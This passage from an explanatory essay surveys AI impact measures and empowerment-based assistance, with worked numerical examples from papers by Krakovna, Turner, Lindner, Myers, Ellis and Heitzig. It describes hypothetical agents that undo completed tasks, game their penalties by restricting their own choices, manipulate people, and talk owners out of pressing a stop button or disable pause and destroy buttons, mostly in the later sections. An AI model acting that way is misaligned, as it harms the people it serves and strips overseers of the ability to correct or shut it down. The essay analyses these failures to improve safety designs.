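Doing nothing can be harmful, though. Lindner and his co-authors point out that a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driving system does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues add that using inaction as the baseline can also leave smaller harms unpenalised. If doing nothing at any point on a winding road leads to a crash, the system receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Designers could use "follow the road" as the baseline instead, but would then need a different baseline for every kind of task.

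An agent that isn't penalised for what other people do may also try to act through them. Suppose a robot moves a vase into a doorway and someone knocks it over. If the robot is penalised for people's reactions, it has a reason to control them, but if it isn't, it has a reason to get them to do damage for it. Turner thought this trade-off might be fundamental. He doubted that anyone could distinguish, without making value judgements, between a robot that forces a person at gunpoint to break a vase and one whose action merely happens to lead to someone breaking it. Krakovna was less sure that penalising the robot for people's reactions would give it a reason to control them, because preventing people from doing anything would itself have a large effect, which the penalty might discourage.

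### Undoing a finished task

The inaction baseline can also give an agent a reason to undo its own good work. Researchers have discussed a medical version of the rescued vase. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for curing a patient who would otherwise have died in March. From March onwards, the patient's survival is a difference from the baseline, and the robot receives a penalty of 0.2 a month. After ten months, the penalties total 2, twice the reward for the cure. The robot would have kept the full reward if it had cured the patient but also caused them to die in March.

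This fault comes from the baseline. It would remain if the penalty depended only on whether the patient was alive, and not on anybody's options. The stepwise baseline removes the fault but, as in the example of the wind and the vase, also removes the agent's reason to close an open door. Turner also noted that an agent might arrange in advance to undo its work. It could build a device that rescues a vase and then puts it back on the belt, so that the agent never has to take a separate action to return it.

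Krakovna and colleagues therefore preferred to keep the inaction baseline and change the task reward. Flo, in a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, explains that an agent has less reason to undo its work if it is rewarded only while the task remains solved. If the robot receives a reward of 0.3 for each month the patient stays well, it gains 0.1 a month after the penalty is subtracted, and it would lose that gain by letting the patient die.

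Lindner and colleagues think this creates new problems. A reward large enough to outweigh the penalty for the patient's survival may also outweigh the penalty for damage the robot does along the way. A robot that is rewarded every month has a reason to avoid being switched off. And many tasks, such as running a factory, are never complete, so the rewards could never begin.

Lindner and his co-authors propose separating the means to a task from its consequences. An agent should be free to close a door it opened to get to the shop, because the open door was a means, but the robot should not undo the patient's survival, which is a consequence of the cure. If designers had a diagram of what causes what, they could find the consequences by following the arrows that lead from the completed task. This would work only for tasks with a clear end, and the paper leaves the general case open.

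The agent in the door example is also penalised for a vase it intends to save, because the simulation assumes that it will do nothing after opening the door. Similarly, an agent that considers jumping can't plan its landing, because in the simulation it can't act once it is in the air. Lindner and his co-authors suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead, to forecast what it will actually do. If that policy includes closing the door, opening it would bring no penalty for the vase.

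### Broken eggs and a broken vase

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a reward for reversibility treats breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire alike. Relative reachability distinguishes them, but it barely penalises further damage once most states are already out of reach. Suppose a kitchen contains seven eggs and a vase, each of which can be whole or broken, giving 2⁸ = 256 states. With γ at 1, breaking the vase alone puts half of them out of reach, for a deviation of 0.5. An omelette that uses all seven eggs puts 254 states out of reach. If the cook also breaks the vase, the number rises to 255, which adds only 1/256 to the deviation.

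| What the agent breaks | States still in reach | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 | 0 |
| The vase | 128 | 0.5 |
| Seven eggs | 2 | 0.992 |
| Seven eggs and the vase | 1 | 0.996 |

Breaking the vase adds 0.5 to an agent's penalty if it isn't cooking, but only 0.004 if it is making the omelette. The experiments that supported relative reachability in 2018 could not have shown this difference, because they used worlds with a single vase or box.

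This happens because of the list of goals rather than the baseline, since the list treats every combination of whole and broken objects as a separate state. Each broken egg therefore halves the number of states in which the vase could make a difference. Designers could instead list one goal for each object. With eight equally weighted goals, one for keeping each object whole, the vase would add 1/8 whether or not the agent had broken the eggs. But the vase would then count for no more than an egg, so designers would again have to decide on weights.

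### Restricting one's own choices

AUP's penalty depends on how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal next, which the agent's own actions can change. An agent that limits its future choices may have less attainable utility left to gain or lose, so its later actions bring smaller penalties. Similarly, a firm fined whenever its capacity changed might do best to close a factory, pay one large fine and have less capacity left to change.

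Stuart Armstrong, who also researches impact measures, described this as inconsistency over time in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. On his definition, an agent is inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its later choices, which means its preferences differ from those of its future self. Its surroundings can then make it give up reward for restrictions that bring it no real advantage.

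People also sometimes give something up to restrict themselves, as the sad person would by deleting an ex's number. That person is better off if this prevents a terrible message, but the agent gains only a lower penalty by restricting itself, and the people whom the penalty should protect may gain nothing.

In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong considered two possible causes. One was that the penalty searches over the agent's possible policies, as AUP does when it calculates optimal values. The other was that a stepwise baseline restarts at every step. He concluded that the search over policies was the cause. He called a penalty that doesn't depend on optimising over the agent's own actions "kinda time-consistent". This failure therefore comes from counting "coulds", so changing the baseline would not fix it. Nayebi's version of AUP, which involves no optimal policy,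 should be less vulnerable to it.

Designers can remove the formal inconsistency by including the restriction in their description of the state, but the agent will behave in almost the same way. The penalty then becomes an ordinary reward that depends on the state, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to change its future self's decisions. However, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* explains that the agent can still put itself in a state where some actions are practically impossible.

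### Whose options the penalty protects

In both relative reachability and AUP, V_x measures what the agent itself could do. Suppose a robot moves a wheelchair ramp from the front door to the garage to make room for a delivery. The robot can put the ramp back at any time, so relative reachability with γ = 1 gives a deviation of zero. But the owner, who uses a wheelchair, can no longer leave the house. If we applied the same formula to her, with two states, indoors and outdoors, the deviation would be 0.5.

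Conversely, AUP heavily penalises an AI agent for connecting to the internet, because this greatly increases what the agent can do, even though nobody else may be worse off. Turner acknowledged that the penalty measures impact on the agent, whereas his theory of felt impact is about whatever matters to the person concerned. He hoped that limiting impact on the agent would also limit impact on people. An agent usually has to gain power to do great damage to people, and penalising changes in its own attainable utility discourages it from gaining power.

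That answer works better for a robot trying to take over the factory than for one that moves a ramp. Moving the ramp doesn't change the robot's power, and most of the harm people suffer from machines might well be of this kind. Turner and colleagues rely on a correlation between the agent's goals and the true goal, which can fail when the agent can do things that people can't. For example, a robot that climbs stairs easily will not protect a lift for somebody who needs it.

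Designers could calculate what the owner could do instead. But they would need a model of her abilities, and a penalty that protected all her options would still protect any she might use to poison someone. Here, what people could do matters less than whether the owner needs the ramp to get on with her life.

### Doubts about the whole approach

One sceptic argued that an impact measure can hardly be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the agent able to do useful things all at once. The sceptic thought that researchers had concentrated on the first two aims and would eventually have to give up the third. Another critic expected AUP to rule out most interesting plans, both catastrophic and useful. In this critic's view, reducing the penalty enough to allow interesting plans would allow catastrophic ones too.

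Turner's theory suggests that catastrophic plans tend to require much larger gains in power than ordinary ones, so there might be a penalty that blocks the first kind and permits the second. Designers would still have to find it, and Lindner and colleagues warn that the usual method of starting with a high λ and gradually lowering it may miss the useful range. Suppose an agent does its job only when λ is below 0.57, and causes serious damage when λ is below 0.53. Designers who lower λ by 0.1 at a time will find that the agent does nothing at 0.6 and causes damage at 0.5.

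In a chaotic world there may be no useful range. Krakovna observed that taking a different route to work could eventually change which people are born, so in a literal sense no action has a low impact. If an agent is penalised for all such effects, its best choice may be to do nothing. A similar problem may arise for people who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of an argument by MacAskill and Mogensen, we can't foresee most of the indirect effects of our actions and have no reason to believe that they do more good than harm. Someone who gives special weight to avoiding harm may therefore have a reason to remain inactive.

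People usually avoid this paralysis by taking responsibility only for effects that are easy to predict. Krakovna feared that if designers gave an agent the same exemption, it might deliberately cause harm through effects that are hard to predict. Limiting its ability to predict would prevent this but make the agent less useful. Lindner and his co-authors note that an agent that predicts well is also more likely to be paralysed, because it can foresee more of what its actions will change.

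Krakovna thought that measures based on options could still work despite chaos. Any two actions will leave the world in different exact arrangements, but an agent can preserve the possibility of having a vase in the room in either case. This answer depends on choosing the goals well. Lindner and his co-authors also recommend comparing probabilities instead of two particular histories, an idea from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein. An agent that goes for a walk may change the date of the next storm without making storms any more likely. Comparing the chance of a storm with and without the walk would then show almost no impact, whereas comparing one simulated future with another could show a large one. As of 2021, Lindner and his co-authors knew of no impact measure that used this method.

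Other critics doubted that even a good impact measure would solve the problems they cared about most. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to change the world so quickly that people would gradually lose control of it. People might then need AI to help them reach agreements, improve institutions and manage new technology. All of these could have large effects, so he wasn't sure what it would mean to tell an AI to have a low impact. He thought impact measures would be most useful if people had decided not to transform the world with AI and were mainly worried about doing so by accident, a situation he considered unlikely.

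Turner listed this among his reasons for pessimism about his own research. He also noted that competing developers might not want to use a penalty that made their systems slower to train or less capable. If low-impact agents were the only safe ones, a single developer who set the penalty too low could undo the caution of all the others.

Krakovna thought the most informative next step was to test impact measures outside grid worlds, for example on Atari games. Turner's later results in SafeLife, a step in that direction, are some evidence against the prediction that a penalty strong enough to help would leave an agent unable to do anything. But the green cells were among the few things an agent could affect in SafeLife, so a penalty based on a single goal learned from random exploration had a fair chance of detecting their loss. A kitchen would be a much harder test because an agent could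 affect many more things there, such as pencil marks, poison and people eating dinner.

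## Measures based on what people would actually do

A penalty based on everything an agent could do will discourage a robot from throwing away poison or erasing pencil marks on a wall. Designers could avoid this by applying the no-coulds rule to the robot. The robot would predict what its owner is going to do, and its penalty would depend only on how much worse it makes that go. Moving her wheelchair ramp would bring a penalty only if she was about to leave the house.

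But such a robot would have to know what she wants, and designers turn to impact measures because they can't write that down. Several researchers have therefore tried a compromise, in which the machine considers many goals a person might have but uses a realistic model of how the person would pursue them.

### Non-obstruction

In 2020, Turner proposed a compromise of this kind, which he called non-obstruction. An AI system is non-obstructive if switching it on leaves a person no worse at achieving any goal in a chosen set S:

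V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off), for every goal P in S

To calculate V_P(off), we work out what the person would really do if they had goal P and the system stayed off, then score the result by P. V_P(on) is the same calculation with the system running. Turner writes pol(P) for the policy the person would follow if P were their goal.

Suppose the woman with the wheelchair might want to spend the afternoon in her garden or at the library. A robot can carry her heavy plant pots, but it may leave them on the ramp.

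| Her goal | Robot off | Robot leaves pots on the ramp | Robot clears the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Library | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The robot that clears the ramp passes the test, but the one that leaves the pots on it fails, because the library goal falls from 5 to 2. The average over the two goals is 5.5 whether this robot is on or off, so a measure that averages over goals, as POWER does, would miss the problem.

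The goals in this test are hypothetical, so the blocked ramp counts even if she is certain to be in the garden all afternoon, and even though a forecast of her actual day would show only a gain. But the test takes her abilities as they are. Suppose she could learn to operate a platform lift at the back door from a long manual. Her optimal value for the library would stay near 5, but if she would actually give up and read an old magazine, worth 2, non-obstruction uses the 2. Attainable utility preservation would track the robot's abilities instead.

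Turner offered non-obstruction as a way of thinking about what people want from a system they can correct. He did not propose that a system calculate it, because nobody can write down pol for a real person.

A reader objected to the rule that no goal may suffer at all. Suppose people can't yet tell which of two goals is theirs, and their current plan would achieve all of the first but only 40% of the second. A system that showed them how to achieve 99% of the first and 90% of the second would break the rule, though most people would welcome the advice. Turner and the reader agreed that this was a problem and that allowing a small loss would handle the likely cases. The system might have to preserve only 98% of what people would achieve without it.

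The same reader worried about generous assumptions in pol. The test depends on an accurate forecast of how people behave. If designers assume that people pursue their goals skilfully, a system could pass the test while leaving those people in a position where one ordinary mistake would be disastrous.

### Counting influence, used or unused

Empowerment is an older measure that needs no such forecast. It is the greatest influence that a person's next few actions could have on the state of the world afterwards. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the standard definition, which dates from 2005:

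empowerment = the highest I(A; S′) under any way of choosing the actions A

I(A; S′) = the average of log₂ [P(s′ given a) / P(s′)]

A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is the state n steps later. The quantity I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing the actions helps someone predict the state. Its unit is the bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities.

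A person is in a room with two doors that lead to different places. If they choose each door half the time, knowing their choice doubles the probability of the place they end up in, from 1/2 to 1, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information. No other way of choosing gives more, so their empowerment is 1 bit. If somebody locks one door, their empowerment falls to 0.

Empowerment would be the same even if the person had used the same door every day for years, because the definition takes the maximum over every possible way of choosing, including ways nobody would adopt. If each action reliably leads to its own outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so it has the same faults as counting options. The sad person's three options give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and losing any one of them leaves 1 bit.

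### Influence under actual behaviour

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) replaces the maximum with the person's actual behaviour. Its "effective empowerment" sums the mutual information between what the person does at each step and some later state, discounting distant steps.

If the person in the room uses the front door 90% of the time, their effective empowerment for that choice is about 0.47 bits. If they always use the front door, it is 0, so locking the back door counts as no loss. This measure is much closer to the no-coulds rule, but oddly, a person who knows exactly what they want scores lower than one who dithers between the doors, even though the first is no less free and may be better off.

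Myers and colleagues proved that effective empowerment can still serve as a stand-in for reward. If it is E, the person's average reward over possible goals is at least

(e/β) × √E

where e is about 2.718 and β here describes how reliably the person picks better actions. The proof requires that the possible goals are spread evenly over all the states, that every state is reachable, and that the calculation looks far enough ahead. Because this is a bound on an average, it doesn't protect any particular goal, as non-obstruction would.

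To estimate the quantity, the assistant learns to make two predictions of later states, one with knowledge of the person's latest action and one without. The gap between the predictions shows how much the action affects those states. The assistant is rewarded for making this gap large, so it never has to guess what the person wants.

Myers and colleagues tested it in a version of the video game Overcooked, where a simulated cook prepares dishes and the assistant passes ingredients. They compared it with an assistant that inferred the cook's reward, one that moved at random, and an older method that estimates empowerment from where random actions would lead. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

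| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Older empowerment method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method performed best in every kitchen, but the older method also works poorly in complicated environments, so this doesn't show that measuring actual behaviour is better than measuring possible behaviour. In a simpler world where the assistant moved obstacles out of a person's way, the two methods performed about equally with two obstacles, but with more obstacles the older one did worse than random movement. None of these tests involved real people.

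Myers and colleagues also warn that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. Having a child limits where a couple can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one. Measuring actual behaviour doesn't solve this problem, because parents may still have less influence over their holidays.

### Finishing what a person was going to write

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to assistants built on large language models. When a programmer writes routine code, anyone could predict the next few lines, so by this measure the programmer has little influence over what happens. An assistant should write those lines and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

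The assistants were trained on programs cut off at a random point. They learned to write the longest continuation whose total probability, according to a language model, was above 2^−η. With η at 0.32, this threshold is about 0.8. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6. The first three have a combined probability of about 0.92, and adding the fourth lowers it to about 0.55, so the assistant learns to write the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

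In tests on 554 programming problems, a language model simulated the programmer. Its success rate was on average 192% higher with these assistants than with an assistant trained on the same programs without the stopping rule. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to try one of these assistants and a comparison assistant without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant had no extra training, and the length of its suggestions was limited.

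| | Trained to empower | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of these people, 78% said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more. The study doesn't show how much of this came from the stopping rule and how much from having fewer and shorter suggestions. For the study, Ellis and colleagues also set η to 4, which lowers the threshold to about 6%, so the assistant learned to write continuations that were much less certain. (An exact wording can be improbable even when its meaning is obvious.)

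A programmer can reject a bad suggestion with one keystroke. Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to assistants that take a person's predictable actions for them. Predictability is a poorer guide there to what someone will be happy to hand over. A woman who has voted for the same party all her life is very predictable, but a machine that filled in her ballot would take away a decision she may care about a great deal.

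### How many goals a person could really achieve

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, return to hypothetical goals. Their robot is not told what anyone wants. It considers many possible goals, each of which is an event that a person might wish to bring about, and calculates

power = log₂ of the sum, over goals g, of V_g²

V_g is the probability that the person would achieve g if they had that goal. The robot models people as acting partly from habit and partly from imperfect planning, so V_g is usually lower than the best they could do. Squaring V_g favours reliable choices. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, since log₂(1² + 1²) = 1. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results, is worth 0 bits, since log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0.

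Suppose a robot can do task A or task B and has a button for each. If the buttons have labels and the person presses the right one, their power under the newer measure is 1 bit. Without labels, the person can only guess, so they get the task they want with probability 1/2, and their power is −1 bit. Ordinary empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the buttons control what happens whether or not the person knows which is which. A robot that maximises the newer measure therefore has a reason to label its buttons.

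The robot also has a reason not to offer too many options. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number is about e^β − 1, where β again describes how reliably the person chooses well. If β is 3, the robot offers 19 options. With more, the person would choose wrongly so often that their power would fall.

In a small simulated test, the robot shared a grid with one person, who could not open a locked door. Without knowing where the person wanted to go, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This shows that the calculation can produce helpful behaviour in a world with one obvious obstacle, but a household is much more complex.

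Giving one person more options can take options from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that empowers its user disempowers a bystander. An assistant that maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest. Across all 106 layouts, the bystander's reward went up and the user's went down.

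A simple sum lets a large gain for one person outweigh another's loss. Heitzig and Potham instead have the robot minimise a total that includes 1/X for each person, where X is the sum of squares in their formula, roughly the number of goals the person can achieve. If two people have two options each, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them loses an option, that person's term rises to 1, so the total is above 1 no matter how many options the other gains. The robot therefore has no reason to leave one person with a single option in order to benefit another.

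### A stop button that nobody is going to press

All these designs depend to some degree on forecasts of behaviour, and the danger of this is clearest for an option that people hardly ever use. Suppose a robot has a stop button, and each day there is a 0.1% chance that its owner will press it and prevent damage worth 1,000. Under a measure based on expected use, the button is worth 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 a day, or nothing if there is no chance that she will press it.

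| Measure | 0.1% chance of use | No chance of use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 1 | 0 |
| Effective empowerment | 0.011 bits | 0 bits |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Suppose the robot could gain 0.5 a day by working slightly faster without the button. If it subtracts the button's expected benefit from this gain, it will keep the button with a 0.1% chance of use and remove the other, although both would stop it equally well.

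The robot could also change the forecast by reassuring the owner. If the chance of her pressing the button falls to 0.01%, the penalty for removing it is only 0.1. A careful calculation would add a penalty of 0.9 for the reassurance, because dangers that she would have stopped now go ahead. But if designers have decided not to penalise the robot for people's reactions, it receives only the 0.1 penalty and removes the button. The owner, who no longer wants to press the button, is then in much the same position as the prisoner who has come to like his cell.

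Even a robot that honestly forecasts what its owner would do may see losing the stop button as an improvement. If it believes that any decision she makes to stop it would be a mistake, it will expect the average day to go better without the button, just as the sad person might expect the average day to go better without the ex's number. People want a stop button for this very situation, since a robot with a faulty goal will tend to think that corrections to it are mistakes.

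One reply is that a sensible forecaster never puts the chance of use at exactly zero. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that it has misjudged its owner and that she would press the button on 5% of days. The overall chance that she presses it on a given day is then 0.05%, which makes the button worth 0.5 a day, just enough to cancel the gain from removing it. This reply works only if the robot also accepts that she would be right to press the button.

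Another reply is that a robot may behave well because it expects its owner to stop it if it misbehaves, so she never needs to press the button. A proper forecast of the world without the button would include the robot's worse behaviour, so the button would have value even though nobody presses it. However, the designers would be relying on the robot to predict its own misconduct and count it as a loss.

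Non-obstruction deals with the case by considering other goals the owner could have. If S includes the goal of keeping the kitchen intact, designers have to ask what she would do if she had that goal and the robot began to wreck the kitchen. She would press the button if there were one, and otherwise she would do worse than if she had never switched the robot on. Reassuring her doesn't help the robot meet the condition, because if she then fails to press the button, V_P(on) falls while V_P(off) stays the same. Turner made a similar point about a shopper who asks a machine for advice and ends up with blue shoes whatever shoes they originally preferred. For most of those preferences, the advice makes the shopper worse off.

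Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button, and that also counts the person's goal of stopping it. The person can achieve the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help and fewer without it. If there is a 1% chance at each step that the person will press either available button, the robot usually enables only the pause button, because its destruction would permanently deprive the person of its help. If the chance of destruction is 0.1%, it enables both, but only when the person could achieve at least about 92 goals without it. If the person could achieve only about one goal alone, it disables both.

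So under this measure, unlike a count of expected use, an unused button has value. The chance that somebody will press the destroy button counts against it, so the robot offers it most readily to people who won't press it. The same reasoning applies to things people could use to harm themselves. In another of the paper's examples, the robot will give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma only if the chance of their taking it is less than about one in a million at each step. Withholding the pill seems protective and withholding the button seems self-serving, but the calculation treats both objects as ways for a person to lose power.

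Their robot may also manipulate people when false beliefs would help those people achieve more. In one example, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If they predict each other correctly, one is certain to achieve their goal and the other has a 1/3 chance. If the robot persuades each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, and each has a 3/4 chance. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging this with a penalty for the gap between how people expect others to behave and how those others will actually behave.

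Designers can also protect the button without estimating what it is worth. Nayebi ranks a usable off-switch above the task, so in his design it doesn't matter whether the chance of use is 0.1% or zero. He also extends his guarantee to agents that create copies of themselves. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to turn other goals into corrigible ones, which give an AI system no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goal. A corrigible goal would remove the usual motive for disabling a stop button, but it is less clear what it implies for a robot that takes away an unused button merely because the button is in its way.
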